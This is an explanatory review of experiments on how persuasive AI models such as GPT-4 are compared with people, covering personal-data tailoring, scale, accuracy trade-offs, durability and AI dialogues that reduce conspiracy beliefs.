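As an invented example, suppose that 40% of the people who debated a human ended up agreeing with their opponent (a converted rating above 3). Their odds of agreeing were 0.4/0.6 = 0.667. Multiplying by 1.812 gives odds of 1.208 for people who debated GPT-4 with personal data, so 54.7% of them ended up agreeing. The probability refers to a comparison between two people, one picked at random from each group.

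| Who ended up agreeing with their opponent? | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the person who debated GPT-4 | 0.547 × 0.600 = 32.8% |
| Only the person who debated a human | 0.453 × 0.400 = 18.1% |
| Both or neither (a tie) | 49.1% |

The pairs in this comparison are hypothetical, because no participant debated both GPT-4 and a human. Of these pairs, 50.9% were not tied, and GPT-4 did better in 64.4% of those, or 32.8% of all pairs. The 64.4% figure is therefore not the share of people GPT-4 persuaded. The share of people who agreed with their opponent rose from 40% to 54.7%.

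Dividing 1.812 by 2.812 is exact when there are only two possible outcomes, as in this example. With five possible ratings, the same odds ratio gives a slightly lower share, about 62% if the people who debated humans had spread their final ratings evenly across the scale. The uncertainty in the estimate matters more, since converting the ends of the confidence interval by the same division gives a range from 56% to 72%.

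The 64.4% figure is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4, given personal information, was more persuasive than human opponents. It does not measure how much further GPT-4 moved people's opinions. *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, an item on the science news site Scimex, simplified the figure to "64% more persuasive". The press release from Springer Nature, the journal's publisher, was closer, describing GPT-4 as more persuasive 64% of the time, but it did not mention that the figure excludes ties.

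### Whether the personal data made the difference

The main comparison is between GPT-4 with personal data and human opponents without it, so it can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the opponent being an AI. Measuring the data's contribution requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it.

Because of a calculation error, the article originally reported that this difference was significant (*P* = 0.04) and concluded that personalized GPT-4 "strongly outperforms" the plain version. In *Author Correction*, published in September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues gave the corrected result that personal data raised the odds by 48.7% (95% interval −2.9% to +127.6%, *P* = 0.07). They now advise caution in crediting the advantage over humans to personalization alone, since part of it may come from GPT-4's general persuasive ability.

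The estimate of 48.7% is still large, but the data are as consistent with almost no benefit from personalization as with a strong one. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the groups were too small for such comparisons. The experiment with political consultants and the one by Argyle and colleagues, which used written messages, found no clear gain from tailoring, so there is little outside support for the higher end of the range.

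The correction keeps the claim that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than people did. Having that information multiplied GPT-4's odds by about 1.49 and the humans' odds by 0.84. The claim depends on the ratio of these two multipliers, which is about 1.8. If the two comparisons are roughly independent, the published intervals imply a 95% interval for that ratio from about 1.0 to 3.1. The evidence for the claim is therefore borderline, and the human opponents also had little time to use the information.

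It is also unclear how personalization would have worked. GPT-4's texts had much the same style with and without personal data. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the data instead changed which points it raised. In a debate on basic income, for example, the model could discuss job security with one person and the cost to taxpayers with another. Testing this hypothesis would require classifying the content of the arguments rather than counting types of words.

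### Many participants became surer of their assigned side

In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants on average moved away from their opponent's side and towards the side they had argued. The earlier version of the study gives averages for two conditions, both of which already had their full 150 debates. Ratings moved 0.22 steps away from the opponent's side after debates between humans without personal data, and 0.14 steps towards it after debates against GPT-4 with personal data. Individual changes varied widely, with standard deviations of about 1.2 steps.

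Salvi and colleagues think the debate format may partly explain this. Participants wrote an argument for their own side before seeing their opponent's, and people who write down reasons for a position may come to believe them. Earlier research had also found that opinions can harden when people express them or encounter opposing views.

The experiment had no control group, so it cannot separate this self-persuasion from the opponent's influence or show how persuasive either kind of opponent was in absolute terms. In a suitable control group, participants would have written the same three texts without receiving replies. If their ratings had moved by, say, −0.4 steps, the human opponents were persuasive, but not enough to cancel out the self-persuasion. If their ratings had not moved at all, the human opponents pushed participants further from the position they were arguing for. The comparison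 between AI and human opponents holds in both cases, because all participants had to write arguments for their side.

GPT-4 with personal data had a significant advantage on topics of low and medium opinion strength but not on topics of high strength, where the odds were 64.2% higher (95% CI −14.7% to +216.1%, *P* = 0.14). The high-strength result is too imprecise to show that AI cannot move strong opinions. Each topic group had only 50 debates per condition, and the overall figure of 81.2% is well within the interval.

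The topic groups were based on the answers of a few dozen Mechanical Turk workers, and they also matched the strength of opinion measured in the debates very poorly. In the list that Salvi and colleagues published with the earlier version, abortion and the death penalty are in the low-strength group, while school uniforms are in the high-strength group.

How much people knew about a topic seemed to matter more. In the data from 820 participants in the earlier version, people changed their rating (in either direction) less often on topics that the Mechanical Turk workers had said they knew well. Each extra point on the five-point knowledge scale was associated with 72.9% lower odds of any change (95% CI −88.7% to −35.1%). The researchers did not assign people different levels of knowledge, so other differences between the topics could explain the pattern.

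Among the demographic traits, only political affiliation had a significant effect. Republicans' odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 60% higher than Democrats' (95% CI 6% to 141%). The analysis included six traits, so this result could be due to chance. It also points in the opposite direction from Bai's finding that messages supporting smoking and gun restrictions persuaded Democrats more.

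### How GPT-4 and people wrote

Salvi and colleagues compared the debate texts with LIWC-22, a program that counts words in psychological and linguistic categories. GPT-4 scored much higher on logical and analytical language. People used "I" and "you" more often and wrote longer texts that were easier to read. In a further analysis, GPT-4 relied heavily on facts and reasoning, while people told more stories, expressed more support and trust, and appealed more to what they had in common with their opponent. GPT-3 and the survey workers in Bai's experiments had differed in similar ways.

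Some of these differences come from the instructions. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and not to address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first. The human debaters had no such limit and wrote more.

The AI messages in Bai's experiments were longer than the human ones, but here GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive with shorter texts. The amount of text therefore cannot explain its advantage, though a short reply may still contain more usable arguments than a long one. The experiment did not vary the length of GPT-4's replies, so it does not show how the model would have done with three paragraphs per stage.

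The comparison also doesn't show that analytical language persuaded people. GPT-4 wrote just as analytically when it had no personal data, yet its advantage over humans was then smaller and not statistically significant. The researchers suggest testing whether GPT-4 would be even more persuasive if it wrote more like people do, with more stories and more expressions of support.

### Most participants recognized the AI

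About three in four participants who debated GPT-4 correctly said afterwards that their opponent was an AI. Those who debated a person did no better than chance, with 52.0% correctly saying their opponent was human (95% CI 47.3% to 56.7%). Participants tended to think easy-to-read texts were written by humans.

GPT-4 with personal data was therefore more persuasive than human opponents even though most participants could tell, at least by the end, that it was an AI. Participants who believed they had debated an AI, correctly or not, also moved further towards their opponent's position. Their odds of greater agreement were 37.4% higher than those of participants who believed they had debated a person (95% CI 3.0% to 83.3%, *P* = 0.03).

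Salvi and colleagues give two possible explanations. People may find it easier to concede a point when they think no human has beaten them. Or they may have read an unusually good argument, changed their minds, and concluded that only an AI could have written it. Participants said whether they thought their opponent was a person or an AI after the debate, so the data fit both explanations.

GPT-4's advantage might have little to do with its arguments if people give way more easily to machines. To test this, the researchers added the participants' beliefs about their opponent to the statistical model. GPT-4 with personal data still raised the odds by 70.2% (95% CI 17.8% to 146.0%), compared with 81.2% without this adjustment. This makes the explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because the debate itself may have shaped those beliefs. A stronger test would tell randomly chosen participants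 at the start whether their opponent was a person or an AI. Gallegos and colleagues did something similar with written messages, and opinions moved about as much with an AI label as without one.

### Assigned sides, time limits and lay opponents

Human opponents often had to defend a position they did not hold, and may have argued it half-heartedly. GPT-4 will argue either side on request. If this explained the AI's advantage, the gap should shrink when the humans believed what they were arguing. Salvi and colleagues checked this in two ways:

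- They added the opponent's own opinion to the statistical model. It had no significant effect on how far participants moved (*P* = 0.22).
- They repeated the analysis with only those opponents whose assigned side matched their own view. GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds by 122.8% (95% CI 6.2% to 367.3%, *P* = 0.03).

The estimated gap was larger with sincere opponents, which counts against the objection. But the smaller sample makes the interval so wide that the advantage could also be much reduced.

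Neither check addresses how assigning sides at random affected the persuadees. A participant who liked school uniforms but had to argue against them agreed with the opponent from the start. If that participant ended up agreeing even more, the opponent had strengthened an existing view rather than changed a mind. The analysis accounts for first ratings, but its main result still combines such cases with people who disagreed with their opponent, the group campaigns usually care about most. The researchers recommend repeating the experiment with pairs who hold opposing views.

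The time limits probably affected people more than GPT-4. In three or four minutes, a human debater had to read, think and type. Those with personal data also had to study six facts about a stranger and work out how to use them in the same time. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge this but did not run a version with more time, so the result for humans with data is weak evidence of how well people can personalize an argument. A canvasser, for example, can prepare for the conversation and may already know the neighbourhood.

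The debate format limits what the study can show about ordinary conversation. Participants were anonymous, took turns on a schedule and argued about topics they had not chosen. Ordinary online arguments have no fixed stages, and people can leave whenever they like. The researchers did not test whether these differences affected the results, and they describe the study as a proof of concept. A later field experiment tested AI-written arguments in ordinary threads on the discussion site Reddit.

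Finally, all the human opponents were lay persuaders, who debated only once and received the same pay whether or not they persuaded anyone. Salvi and colleagues cite earlier research that rated Prolific's data quality above that of its competitors, which is a reason to trust the participants' ratings but doesn't suggest that they were good at debating. The researchers propose testing people with experience in competitive debating, political campaigns or public communication. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested such experts against newer models in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, the first version of their paper, and found that AI was more persuasive than the experts too.

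## Whether tailoring a message to its reader makes AI more persuasive

A canvasser who knows that the next house belongs to a retired nurse might talk about hospitals rather than taxes. Campaigns try to do the same using data about voters, which is called microtargeting. The practice became notorious after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target advertisements in the 2016 US presidential election. Salvi and colleagues point out that microtargeting is limited by the work of profiling people and writing a separate message for each type. A language model removes most of the writing work. If tailoring works, AI has an advantage over human writers even if it argues no better, since no team of people could write a new message for every voter.

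Tailoring can help only if different people respond to different arguments. In an invented example, an argument about cost moves younger readers by 10 points and older readers by 6, while an argument about safety does the reverse. A campaign that sends everyone the same argument gains 8 points on average, and one that sends each group the better argument gains 10. If both arguments moved both groups by 8 points, knowing a reader's age would not help. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, cite research in which political messages mostly moved different groups by similar amounts. They also cite a large study of microtargeting without AI that found an advantage, but only on some issues.

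### GPT-4 with the right data, the wrong data and no data

Hackenburg and Margetts built a web application that inserted participants' survey answers into the instructions for GPT-4, which then wrote a message for each person on the spot. They recruited Americans through Prolific in 2023 and had usable answers from 8,587 of them. Everyone first reported ten attributes: age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. The application then assigned each person at random to one of four groups:

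- The control group (10% of participants) read nothing.
- The untargeted group (16%) read a message of about 200 words that GPT-4 had written to persuade "a person", without any data.
- The correctly targeted group (64%) read a message for which GPT-4 had received one, three, five, seven or nine of the participant's own attributes. Its instructions were to choose arguments, tone and style to suit them, but not to mention them.
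- The wrongly targeted group (10%) read a message that GPT-4 had written from the same instructions, but with attributes that did not match the participant's.

A young Catholic plumber in the last group might have read a message meant for an elderly atheist. This group was necessary because the targeting instructions not only included personal data but also described GPT-4 as a specialist in microtargeting, which could have changed its writing by itself. Comparing messages based on correct data with messages based on incorrect data holds the rest of the instructions constant.

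Each message argued for a fixed position on digital privacy, sanctions on China, support for NATO or renewable energy. Participants then answered five questions about the issue. The table gives the persuasive effects relative to the control group, and the *P* values compare correctly targeted messages with untargeted ones.

| Persuasive effect, pp | Wrong data | Right data | No data | *P*, right data against none |
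|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.03 | 8.02 | 6.37 | 0.171 |
| Sanctions on China | 4.21 | 7.29 | 11.94 | < 0.001 |
| Support for NATO | 0.96 | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.042 |
| Renewable energy | 0.14 | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.547 |
| Weighted average | 3.12 | 4.83 | 6.20 | 0.226 |

On average, GPT-4's messages were 1.4 points less persuasive when it had correct data about the reader than when it had none. The *P* value implies a 95% interval from about −3.6 to 0.8 points, so correct targeting might have made the messages a few points less persuasive, but it is unlikely to have made them even one point more persuasive. The targeted messages did significantly worse on China and NATO. Hardly anyone changed their view on renewable energy, probably because support was already very high.

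GPT-4 was less persuasive with the wrong data about the reader than with no data (*P* = 0.016). It was 1.7 points more persuasive with the right data than with the wrong data, with an implied interval from −0.6 to 4.1. The estimated effect of the right data is therefore positive when compared with wrong data but negative when compared with no data. A study that compared only matched with mismatched messages would have reported a possible gain from targeting, even though a campaign that could leave the data out would have had no reason to use them.

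The instructions to microtarget may have weakened the targeted messages by producing worse arguments, with correct data only partly making up for this. Alternatively, messages aimed at one type of person may have left out points that most people would have found convincing. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because no group read messages written with the microtargeting instructions but without any attributes.

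Using more data about the reader did not clearly help either. Each additional attribute raised the effect by an estimated 0.13 points (*P* = 0.20), and messages based on nine attributes were not significantly more persuasive than messages based on one. No single attribute was more useful than the others. People aged 46 or older responded more to targeted messages than younger people did, but Hackenburg and Margetts tested six traits for such differences, so this one could have appeared by chance.

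They suggest three possible reasons for the result. The most persuasive argument for a policy may be largely the same for every reader. GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups believe. Or it may have learned in training a single typical opinion for each group, so that its messages to Democrats, for example, relied on a stereotype that many Democrats found off-putting. The experiment did not test these explanations against each other. Readers of correctly targeted messages were 3 percentage points more likely than readers of untargeted ones to think an AI had written the text, which fits the last two explanations.

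### Messages matched to personality

Two other research groups published more favourable results in the same year from tailoring messages to psychological traits. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had ChatGPT write messages to suit a reader's psychological profile and found them significantly more influential than non-personalized messages. Their seven sub-studies had 1,788 participants, averaging about 255 each. In one, Study 3b, participants reported how persuasive they found the message and how willing they were to donate. These outcomes do not measure changes in opinion or behaviour.

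*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) matched political advertisements to openness, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys new ideas and experiences. In two studies, with 440 and 804 participants, people rated advertisements that matched their own level of openness as more persuasive.

Much the same team then tested whether a warning would remove the advantage (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*). In three studies, some participants saw a pop-up warning them about advertisements tailored to their personality. The targeted advertisements kept their advantage over untargeted ones even with the warning. This makes it less likely that the first findings were a fluke, though a replication by other researchers would be stronger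 evidence.

Hackenburg and Margetts found some evidence that tailoring can slightly change readers' impressions of a message without making it more persuasive. When asked what kind of person would find the message most compelling, readers of correctly targeted messages were 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of untargeted ones to choose someone "somewhat similar" to themselves, but their opinions moved no further. The question was about the message's ideal audience, not its quality, so the result does not replicate the ratings in the personality studies.

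Personality may also be more useful for tailoring than details such as age and religion, which reveal little about whether someone prefers caution or adventure. Neither Hackenburg and Margetts nor Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 personality data, so the favourable ratings for personality matching and the doubtful results on opinion change come from different kinds of tailoring.

Teeny and Matz published a letter warning against treating the GPT-4 result as proof that generative AI cannot improve personalized persuasion. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed and denied having claimed otherwise. They had tested one model with one set of instructions, and had written that their finding might be a lower bound on what such models can do. Both they and Matz's group expected some forms of AI personalization to work, so they disagreed less than the two headline results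 suggest.

### Generic, tailored and interactive arguments

A model can also adapt to people by talking with them. Argyle and colleagues compared this with tailoring in two studies on controversial political issues in the United States, where language models produced generic messages, microtargeted messages and conversations. They based the comparison on two theories of persuasion. According to one, customized messages work better because they fit the person. According to the other, the elaboration likelihood model, people are more likely to change their minds permanently if they think actively about an argument, which a conversation might encourage.

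All versions were about equally persuasive. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) reports an average shift of roughly 2.5 to 4 points towards the opposing argument. According to the article, the approach that often did worst was motivational interviewing, a counselling technique in which the persuader asks questions to draw out people's own reasons for changing. Tailoring or interaction may still have a small benefit, which would be hard to detect when the total effect was only a few points.

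### A test with 19 models and 707 issues

Detecting a small benefit takes a very large sample. Suppose personal data add 0.43 points and individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the worked example at the start. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, an experiment would need about 34,000 people each in the groups with and without personalization.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reached roughly that scale, with 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults on Prolific, collected in three preregistered studies between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated a political position from 0 to 100, explained their view in their own words, and then discussed it with one of 19 models. The models ranged from one small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most advanced models of early 2025. Participants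 only had to stay for two turns to be paid, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

The researchers tried three ways of using personal data:

- They added the participant's first rating and written explanation to the model's instructions.
- They trained models further on persuasive conversations from the first study, about half of which came with personal data. The data covered the person's opinion and reasons, plus nine items such as age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI.
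- They trained a reward model, a second model that predicts how much each possible reply would change the participant's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies per turn and sent the one with the best prediction. For a random half of participants, the reward model could also use the personal data.

Across all methods, personalization raised the persuasive effect by 0.43 points (95% CI 0.22 to 0.64), from 8.5 points without it, which made a conversation only about 5% more persuasive. No method added more than 1 point, so the elaborate ones did little better than telling the model what the person thought.

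These data were better than those Hackenburg and Margetts had given GPT-4. The model could read each person's opinion and their reasons for holding it, instead of having to guess their beliefs from demographic traits. Poor information is therefore a less likely explanation for the small gain.

Other changes to the AI mattered more. The last column gives the persuasive effect without each change.

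| Change | Gain, pp (95% CI or *P*) | Effect without it, pp |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data, all methods | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) | 8.5 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 (*P* = 0.003) | 9.8 |
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) | 10.6 |
| Instructions to focus on facts and evidence | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) | 8.3 |
| Reward model, openly available models | 2.32 (*P* < 0.001) | 7.3 |
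| Conversation instead of a static message, GPT-4o | 2.94 (*P* < 0.001) | 6.1 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 (*P* < 0.001) | 8.6 |
| Conversation instead of a static message, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 (*P* < 0.001) | 6.9 |

The figure for computing power is a trend across models that also differ in other ways. Among models that companies trained with their own undisclosed methods, the trend was weak and uncertain, at 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85). The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the researchers attribute the gap between them to the training OpenAI added after the initial stage. Such training can evidently change persuasiveness more than any kind of personalization the researchers tested.

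The advantage of conversation contradicts Argyle and colleagues' finding that interaction had no clear benefit. Sample size may explain part of the discrepancy, as *Levers* implies when it describes the earlier work as smaller in scale. But the studies also differed in their countries, issues, models and the instructions they gave the models. The conversations' greater length may also account for some of their advantage.

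The models followed one of eight sets of instructions, two of which required them to adapt to the person. Deep canvassing means drawing out and listening to someone's views before offering arguments. Moral reframing means presenting a position in terms of the listener's own moral values. Both made the models significantly less persuasive than the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The most persuasive instructions told the models to give many facts and pieces of evidence, regardless of who they were talking to. The researchers caution that listening and moral appeals may work better coming from a person, for instance because people see AI as less empathic.

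Conversations with more fact-checkable claims were also more persuasive. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of 0.30 points (0.23 to 0.38), and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasive effects across all conditions. The researchers inferred that AI might surpass elite human persuaders because it can produce a lot of information quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues later tested this idea by comparing AI with experts.

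### Accuracy and durability

The changes that made AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. The researchers used GPT-4o to identify 466,769 fact-checkable claims, then used a version of it with web search to rate each one's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, these ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). 81% of the claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for calling a claim accurate.

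Instructions to focus on facts lowered the share of claims that were accurate. With them, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older version, and using the reward model lowered the accuracy of the openly available models by 2.2 percentage points. A model that has to supply many facts may run out of true ones that support its case, though the experiment does not establish this as the cause.

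To test whether false claims are themselves persuasive, the researchers told one large model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but its persuasive effect did not rise and may have fallen slightly (−0.73 points, *P* = 0.157). Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. Inaccuracy therefore seems more likely to be a by-product of making many claims than the reason they persuade. The evidence for this is limited, because the instruction to fabricate increased inaccuracy only slightly.

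The researchers also estimated what a campaign could achieve with the best combination of model, instructions, training and personal data. They used a statistical model to identify the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. The average effect in these was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 points across all conversations. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, the effect was 26.1 points. In the 500 conversations, the AI made an average of 22.5 fact-checkable claims, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

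One month after the first study, the researchers asked participants who had talked with GPT-4o to give their opinion again. Among those who returned for the follow-up, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

### Why the results differ

The three experiments below measured opinions and directly tested the effect of using personal data. Salvi and colleagues reported odds. The table roughly converts these to points at the rate their linear regression suggests, so 81.2% higher odds become about 9 points.

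| Experiment | Format | Gain from personal data, pp (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Static message | −1.4 (−3.6 to 0.8) |
| Salvi and colleagues, corrected | Short debate | about 6 (−0.4 to 12) |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Dialogue | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) |

The estimates' intervals overlap, and a true gain of about half a point in all three formats would fit every row, so the differences between the estimates could be mostly chance. With only 150 debates per condition, the GPT-4 experiment needed an estimate above roughly 6 points to show a significant benefit from personal data. An experiment of that size will either miss a small effect or make it look far too large. Sample size is the best-supported explanation for the apparently conflicting results because it follows from the published numbers and needs no further assumption about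 how persuasion works.

Sample size does not explain the findings of Matz's and Simchon's groups, whose participants rated texts. To determine whether the outcome measured or the type of data made the difference, an experiment would need to match messages to personality and record participants' ratings of the messages as well as their opinions before and after reading. It would also need both untargeted and mismatched messages, because the estimate for GPT-4 changed sign depending on which was used for comparison.

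Another possible explanation is that conversation makes personal data redundant. Over seven turns, people tell a chatbot what they believe and what worries them, so a model that starts without their data soon catches up with one that had it. In the *Levers* study, the simplest form of personalization gave the model the participant's opinion and reasons, which someone might type in a first reply anyway. In the debates, GPT-4 had much less chance to learn about participants, since they wrote only three texts and often argued against their own view, so six facts about their background might have helped it more.

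The idea that conversation makes personal data redundant is conjecture, and one result suggests it is not the full explanation. If it were, personal data should help most in static messages, where the model has no chance to learn about its reader, but Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit in that format. The idea could still be right if demographic data are a poor substitute for what people say about themselves. *Levers* estimated the effect of personal data only in dialogues, so it cannot show whether the effect would have been larger in static messages. A direct test would vary whether the model is given the participant's opinion and reasons, and whether it sends one, three or seven replies. If conversation makes this information redundant, its benefit should shrink as the number of replies grows.

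## AI dialogues about conspiracy theories and election candidates

In the best-known experiments on AI persuasion, participants told the model what they believed and why before it began to argue. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) used this method on conspiracy theories, which explain events as secret plots by powerful people. Many psychologists considered belief in such theories a prime example of resistance to evidence. One popular explanation is that the theories satisfy a need for certainty or control that facts can do little to change.

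Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier attempts to change conspiracy beliefs had failed because they used the wrong facts. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people may hold the same theory for different reasons. A standard rebuttal can miss the points that convinced them, whereas a language model can reply to whatever a person brings up.

The study had a control group but no human persuaders.

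### Three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo

The researchers ran two main experiments in 2024 with Americans from CloudResearch, an online survey panel. Both followed the same steps:

1. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing. On the next page, they described the evidence or events that had led them to believe it.
2. GPT-4 Turbo condensed their answer into one sentence. Participants rated that sentence from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"), with 50 meaning "uncertain".
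3. The researchers randomly assigned 60% of participants to discuss the theory with GPT-4 Turbo. The model knew their reasons and their rating, and had instructions to persuade them that the theory was wrong. The other 40% talked with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs make better pets.
4. After three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average, everyone rated the sentence again.

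Participants knew they were talking to an AI. Its replies often ran to hundreds of words, and it could not search the internet.

The analysis included only people who named a genuine conspiracy theory, rated it at 50 or higher and accepted the AI's summary of it. People chosen for their high ratings tend to give slightly lower ratings the next time, even if nobody argues with them. The control group shows how large this drop was.

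| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect, pp (95% CI) | 16.8 (13.8 to 19.7) | 12.3 (10.1 to 14.7) |
| Relative fall in belief after discussing the theory | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| Relative fall in belief in the control group | 1.0% | 2.9% |

A smaller experiment on Lucid, a panel whose members tend to be less attentive, found an effect of 11.0 points (5.9 to 16.1).

### What a 20% reduction means

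The widely quoted reduction of about 20% is a drop in the average rating. Someone who starts at 80 and falls by 20% ends at 64, still on the "true" side of the scale. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the people who discussed their theory ended below 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

The psychologist Robbie Sutton objected that most participants still believed their theory afterwards, and nearly three quarters of those who discussed their theory did stay at 50 or above. In practice, a fall from 90 to 70 could matter a great deal if people act on a theory only when they are almost certain of it, but it would change little if leaning towards the theory is enough for them to act.

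The second experiment provides some evidence on this, although it measured intentions rather than actions. People who had discussed their theory became more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted it, and to ignore or argue with other believers. Their intention to join protests in support of the theory did not fall significantly, but few had wanted to protest before the discussion.

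The dialogues also had less effect on people who cared most about their theory. Among those who called it extremely important to their view of the world, the effect was 5.8 points (0.3 to 11.4), about a third of the overall effect in the first experiment.

### Durability, other theories and accuracy

The researchers recontacted participants in the first experiment after 10 days and two months. Average belief had barely changed since the end of the conversation, with an estimated difference of 0.03 points at two months (−2.24 to 2.31). About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

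This effect faded much less than the one in the *Levers* study of British policy issues, where around 40% remained after a month. One possible reason is that a conspiracy theory often rests on a few factual claims, and someone who has understood why a flag seemed to wave on the Moon can recall the explanation later. Policy opinions also depend on values and on what people hear from day to day. Neither experiment tested this possibility, and neither followed up people whom a human had persuaded, as later research with champion debaters and canvassers did.

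Participants in the first experiment had also rated their belief in 15 well-known conspiracy theories. Among people who talked about their theory, average belief in the theories they had not discussed was 3.1 points lower after the dialogue, while in the control group it was 1.6 points higher. Two months later, the first group's average was still 2.5 points below its starting level.

A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims by the AI, taken from example conversations on the 11 main groups of theories, and rated 127 as true, one as misleading and none as false. The sample is small compared with the thousands of conversations, but it suggests that GPT-4 Turbo rarely invented facts. It was arguing against theories, such as a faked Moon landing, that others had already collected plenty of evidence against. A model that must defend an arbitrary policy position may have fewer true facts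 to draw on.

### A comparison with earlier attempts at debunking

Costello and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which earlier interventions against conspiracy beliefs had an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations across 273 estimates. Their own effects were 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations, five to seven times as large. Since people designed and wrote the earlier interventions, the difference might look like a large advantage for AI.

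Part of the gap comes from the choice of participants. The effect of 16.8 points equals 1.15 standard deviations, so the standard deviation was only about 15 points. It was this small because everyone in the analysis started in the upper half of the scale. In a sample that included sceptics, the standard deviation might be 30 points, and the same change would equal 0.56 standard deviations. Many earlier studies also presented their arguments to randomly chosen online workers, some of whom did not believe the theory and so had little belief to lose.

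Even 0.56 is well above 0.16, so the AI dialogues probably worked better than typical earlier interventions. But those were mostly general messages or lessons in resisting misinformation, so the comparison doesn't show how well a knowledgeable person would have done with eight minutes and the believer's own list of reasons.

### The expression of concern and the corrected data

In 2026, *Science* published an expression of concern about the article, warning readers of an unresolved problem. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had learned that some published values were hard to reproduce from the public data. They investigated and reported two problems to the journal. The analysis code had not applied the screening criteria as the article described, and an error in merging code had added extraneous spliced rows to the public dataset.

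The researchers gave *Science* a corrected analysis, which the journal was evaluating when it published the notice. They reported that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Thomas Costello, the lead author, said none of the findings or conclusions would change, according to Retraction Watch's article *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

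On 29 September 2026, the researchers released corrected data in *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. After screening, the data contain 748 participants from the first experiment and 1,346 from the second. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 had complete belief ratings from before and after the conversation. The original article had reported 2,190 believers. The description of the new data still gives the main result as a reduction of about 20% but lists no other corrected effects, so the more precise figures above are those originally published. The researchers made this correction themselves, and the journal's earlier notice had left the outcome of its evaluation open.

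Reanalyzing the original data can correct mistakes in it but can't show that the effect occurs again. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The original team has also repeated the procedure with new participants.

### Which parts of the dialogue matter

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the dialogue at a time to find out why it persuaded people. Their final analysis of the first experiment included 1,290 participants. GPT-4 again argued against a conspiracy theory that each participant had named.

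| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief, pp (95% CI) |
|---|---|
| Original procedure | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) |
| AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) |
| AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) |
| AI may not use evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) |

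Two further groups tested whether the way of measuring belief had created the effect, and their results also resembled those of the original procedure.

Only the ban on evidence clearly weakened the dialogue. Other changes, such as announcing the AI's purpose, may have had smaller effects that went unnoticed, because each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the original effect.

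When instructed to argue without evidence, GPT-4 made an average of 0.7 specific empirical claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. It used more stories and analogies, and often asked participants to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of the 9/11 attacks. The researchers acknowledge that the instruction removed several things at once, including facts, sources and precision. It also added emotional appeals, which may have put some participants off. In one exploratory analysis, conversations with more appeals to harm and empathy had slightly smaller effects.

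The short replies contained about half as many words and a third fewer claims, with no detectable loss of persuasiveness. In the *Levers* study, by contrast, conversations with more fact-checkable claims were more persuasive. This may be because a believer with three reasons for a conspiracy theory needs good answers to those reasons more than a long list of other facts, while people with only a loose opinion on a policy are swayed by the number of facts. The difference could also arise because *Just the Facts* was not precise enough to detect a loss of persuasiveness.

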